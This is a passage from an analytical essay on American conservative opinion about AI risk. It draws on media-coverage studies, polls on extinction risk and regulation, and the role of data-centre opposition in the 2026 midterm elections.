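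Most of the examples of "misuse" that Allaham and colleagues quote from right-leaning sites are complaints that officials or companies would use AI to push a leftist agenda and suppress conservative opinion, rather than warnings about threats such as a terrorist designing a virus. The discrimination category includes the same sites' complaints about Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers and about moderation systems that protect women more than men. Fear of "woke AI" therefore accounts for a good deal of the first two rows of the table.

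The socioeconomic category includes lost jobs, inequality and the concentration of power, which are Josh Hawley's main themes. Right-leaning sites gave these subjects the least attention of any group. Sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as right-centre gave them the most, at 40.2 per cent, but about four-fifths of that group's articles came from the business publications Forbes and Fortune.

The two sides also described different failures of AI systems. Left-leaning sites wrote about unreliable products, such as a chatbot whose "crude guardrails" break easily, while right-leaning sites wrote about AI that might annihilate humankind or escape human control. Some conservative readers had therefore seen the safety researchers' argument before the disputes of 2025 and 2026. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this difference in coverage but do not count them.

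Right-leaning sites supplied only 5.8 per cent of the American articles, or roughly 460. Three of these sites, Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller, published 354 of them. NewsBusters exists to expose liberal bias in the media, so it would naturally look for it in chatbots too. The collection also leaves out paywalled articles and the podcasts and radio programmes on which Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck and Tucker Carlson do most of their talking.

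### Fox News

*Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) examines how Fox News has discussed AI risks since the release of ChatGPT. Hansen finds that the network mainly presents them in three ways: as a Chinese threat to the nation, as ideological overreach by "the Left", and as something for individuals to deal with themselves. Hansen calls this pattern a "red-techno scare", meaning a new form of anti-communism.

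Each of these frames implies a response other than rules for American developers. People who see China as the danger will want America to build faster, and people who fear leftist control will want fewer rules. If the danger is a phone scammer imitating a grandson's voice, and the grandmother is responsible for protecting herself, then the response is for her to be more careful. Hansen argues that such coverage limits which kinds of regulation people regard as legitimate.

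Hansen uses a specially designed form of discourse analysis, which interprets how people talk about a subject. The method can reveal assumptions that a count of topics would miss, but two readers may interpret the same broadcast differently. A Fox viewer could reply that Chinese hacking is a real danger and that reporting it is not a "scare". Hansen openly aims to promote a way of discussing AI centred on "human flourishing", and describes Fox's coverage as part of an attempt to "reconstruct capitalism". Fox has also broadcast other warnings, including Elon Musk telling Carlson that AI could take control of civilisation.

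Coverage of data centres fits Hansen's account. Berger, writing for Media Matters, reports that people on Fox News and Fox Business blamed opposition to data centres on "far-left activists", and that some accused opponents of having ties to China. The investor Kevin O'Leary said on Fox Business that the Chinese government was fuelling the protests. According to Media Matters, Fox News later apologised on air and said there was "no evidence" for his claim. Media Matters is left-leaning, so its agreement with Hansen is weaker evidence than a neutral observer's would be.

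### A partisan collection of clips

The same caution applies to the Media Matters survey of right-wing commentators, which draws mostly on clips from May and June 2026. It quotes a dozen critics of AI or data centres and nine supporters. One of the critics is Jimmy Dore, a comedian who made his name on the left. The quotations come with dates and programme names, so they are good evidence of what each person said, but they are poor evidence of how conservative commentators divide overall, because Media Matters chose whom to include.

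Several critics in the collection talked about surveillance or lost jobs. Mollie Hemingway, a Fox News contributor, sympathised with graduates who had booed commencement speakers for praising AI, because she thought AI had ruined their job prospects. Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor and co-host of the "All-In" podcast, complained that AI had not raised large companies' profit margins. Megyn Kelly was the only one in these clips to raise a threat to human life. Alex Jones came close when he said AI was "being deployed to make us obsolete", but he blamed "globalists" for deploying it.

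Two co-hosts of the "PBD Podcast" disagreed about data centres on 11 May. Tom Ellsworth said the centres "deserve the rap they're getting", while Adam Sosnick suggested that neighbours bothered by the noise could wear earmuffs or move.

### What Republicans tell pollsters

In an October 2026 poll, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans whether the growth of AI carried a high risk of various harms. The poll is the fullest recent comparison of the parties. The figures below come from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

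| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| High risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% |

Majorities in both parties also saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and hack secure computer systems. More than twice as many Republicans worried about people losing the ability to decide for themselves as worried about extinction. The first fear resembles what researchers call passive loss of control.

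Barely a third of Republicans shared the concern about inequality, which is close to Hawley's, and that looks bad for the populists. But Democrats use the phrase "economic inequality" more than Republicans do. Hawley talks about a trucker who can't support his family and billionaires who answer to nobody, and a pollster who asked about those might get a different result.

Poll results on extinction risk depend heavily on the wording of the question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, while 33 per cent of Americans told ABC that the risk was high. The two results are compatible, because someone who thought AI had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone could sensibly be concerned without calling the risk high.

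The political gap is recent. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 per cent. More capable AI cannot explain the gap by itself, since both groups saw the same progress. AI developers' alliance with Donald Trump may have made liberals more suspicious of AI and reassured conservatives.

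Republicans and Democrats are closer on remedies. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Quinnipiac found in 2026 that 86 per cent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If 30 per cent of those polled were Republicans, most Republicans would have supported the standards even if everyone who did not was a Republican.

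Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent hold this view, according to an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October. The finding helps people who want a slowdown, but it doesn't show that the public would accept one if China kept developing AI. Gallup's question did not mention China either. A conservative might support safety rules in the abstract but change their mind after hearing Beck describe his grandchildren living under Chinese AI.

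Republicans are also more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 54 per cent of Republicans did, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. Republicans are usually more suspicious of federal regulation, so the gap is probably partly due to Donald Trump being president, and it could easily reverse under a Democrat.

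The evidence so far suggests that Republicans and Democrats differ more in how much they worry about extinction from AI than in whether they want rules for it. But Republicans would not necessarily vote for a candidate who promised such rules, since people can support a policy and care much more about other issues, such as the price of petrol.

### What might change conservatives' minds

Safety advocates who court conservatives often start by appealing to values such as faith, family or the nation. Psychologists call this moral reframing. In a 2013 experiment, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave people different articles about the environment. One stressed the harm people do to nature. Earlier research had found that conservatives care more than liberals about purity, so another article described pollution as contamination and urged readers to purify the environment. Conservatives who read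 that article expressed about as much support for environmental protection as liberals did.

Rachel Bovard's warnings about transhumanism and Joe Allen's about a "digital abomination" appeal to a similar sense of purity. The experiment does not show that this is the right way to warn conservatives about superintelligence. It measured attitudes just after people had read an article, on a subject where conservatives mostly knew what the problem was but cared less about it. People who doubt that AI will ever be dangerous are unmoved for a different reason.

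*Why They Disagree* suggests that this second reason matters more. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, beliefs about causes, and values. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs on existential risk, compared with 37 per cent of those on jobs. Many of the conclusions about jobs are compatible because AI can make a country richer and still put a particular group out of work.

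The guests disagreed about existential risk mainly because they had different forecasts and different beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, thinks the danger is manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will become capable and whether people could recover from a failure. Values mattered much more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as real human connection.

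If conservatives reason in the same way, an appeal to purity should work better against chatbot companions than against superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI will remain a tool needs an explanation of how it could become something else. This is consistent with AE Studio's report from Congress that Republican lawmakers became alarmed when they heard how little developers understand their models. But podcast guests are mostly experts with worked-out opinions. Many voters have never made a forecast about AI and may adopt one from somebody they trust. In that case, Trump calling the danger a hoax matters more than how an advocate phrases the warning.

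In three experiments published in 2025, with 10,800 people in total, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and lost jobs. This is evidence against a common complaint from the left, that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. It also suggests that populists can warn about extinction and unemployment together. The experiments do not show how long the worry lasts, or whether readers would stay worried if a president they support disputed the warnings.

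### The 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 tested public opinion of the AI industry, mostly through the issue of data centres. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites Annenberg polls in which opposition to data centres rose from 49 per cent earlier in the year to 61 per cent in the summer. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 76 per cent of Democrats, 67 per cent of independents and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities.

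Republican candidates had to choose between these voters and Trump, who said that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have a data centre. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, predicted in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only", promised a moratorium and won. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who had voted for tax breaks for the developers, lost to Sherrod Brown. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned earlier in the year that data centres were an "anchor" around Husted's neck.

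Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Super PACs favouring rapid AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories, Chow reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

In NBC News' exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it a major factor. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the issue as data centres, while Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes it as AI and data centres together. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026), Climate Power, an advocacy group that promoted the issue, cites a Hart Research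 exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas.

#### Why the effect of AI is hard to isolate

Voters had many other reasons to punish Republicans. CBS News (2026) found that they were unhappy about inflation and the economy, and that most thought Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and military action against Iran had been a mistake. CBS called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Aidan Yao, an investment analyst, told Reuters that it looked more like a referendum on AI. Exit polls can't show which view is right, because a voter who calls five issues major factors might have voted the same way without any one of them.

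Democrats were also more engaged with the election than Republicans before the AI disputes of the autumn. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,554 adults between 6 and 12 July and found that 39 per cent of Democrats had thought a lot about the election, compared with 22 per cent of Republicans. At a similar point in 2022, Republicans had been slightly more engaged.

The August survey could make data centres seem to have influenced votes more than they did. Among people who opposed them, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25 per cent for the Republican, a lead of 23 points. But Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres. A sample that was 30 per cent Democratic, 40 per cent independent and 30 per cent Republican would produce the 65 per cent total opposition that the researchers found. In that sample, Democrats would make up 35 per cent of the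 opponents and Republicans 24 per cent, so party loyalty alone would account for 11 of the 23 points.

The researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics and still found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats. This is better evidence than the raw lead, but causation could run the other way. A voter who already preferred Hinojosa might have adopted her view of data centres after hearing her speeches.

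CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mostly for Republicans. Some may have switched parties or stayed at home. In Wisconsin, voters in a Marquette poll strongly opposed data centres but ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

Local ballot measures are better evidence of opinion because people voted directly on data centres, without having to choose a party. By one count, voters in ten states decided 41 measures to restrict data centres and sided against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. More than half the measures were in Ohio. These towns and counties are not typical of the country, since measures usually get onto the ballot where people are already angry, but such a one-sided result would be hard to achieve without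 conservative votes.

Even the ballot measures reveal little about voters' views on catastrophic risk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thinks data centres represent voters' fear of "being replaced by AI" as well as rising energy prices. When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry, and some of them may not have been thinking of anything like extinction.

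#### Money for cautious Republicans

Some of the campaign money supported Republicans who favour regulation. Early in 2026, Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic, ran advertisements for Senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Blackburn had helped to defeat the moratorium on state AI laws.

A fair test of the AI safety message would compare similar Republicans in similar districts, some of whom campaigned for AI safety while others avoided the subject. Counting how many AI safety candidates won would be a poor test, because campaign groups like to back likely winners, and Republicans might lose in a Democratic year whatever they said about AI. Abbott's defeat is also hard to interpret. He may have turned against data centres too late, or voters may have believed him and rejected him over something else.

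### Do commentators lead their audience or follow it?

YouGov found that conservatives' worry about extinction hardly changed after 2023, although Bannon and Allen were warning their audience about AI throughout that time. Their warnings may have had little effect, or they may have alarmed some conservatives while Trump, David Sacks and others reassured about as many.

On data centres, several broadcasters argued against public opinion. "I know they're not popular. I get it," Dan Bongino told his listeners in May before defending them, and Beck told opponents that they were wrong. People on Fox blamed the left and China for the opposition. Most Republicans still opposed a local data centre in August and again on election day. The broadcasters may have reduced that opposition, since it was well below the level among Democrats.

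Abbott followed his voters, or tried to. Carlson and Matt Walsh made complaints about data centres that most Republicans already shared, but it is harder to tell whether they were following their audiences. Carlson had worried about AI since at least 2023, long before data centres became an election issue, so he did not take up AI just because his audience disliked data centres. He may still have chosen to talk about them in 2026 because he knew people would listen.

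Experiments can separate the two directions of influence. In September 2020 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid some regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead for up to seven hours a week, and compared them with viewers who kept their usual habits. The people who switched learned different facts about the news and changed some of their opinions, which shows that their viewing had been influencing them. Researchers could run a similar experiment by paying conservatives to listen to either Bannon or Bongino on AI and asking them a month later how likely they thought extinction was. They could also interview the same listeners every year, because polls that question different people each time cannot distinguish a broadcaster who changed his listeners' minds from one who lost the listeners who disagreed with him.
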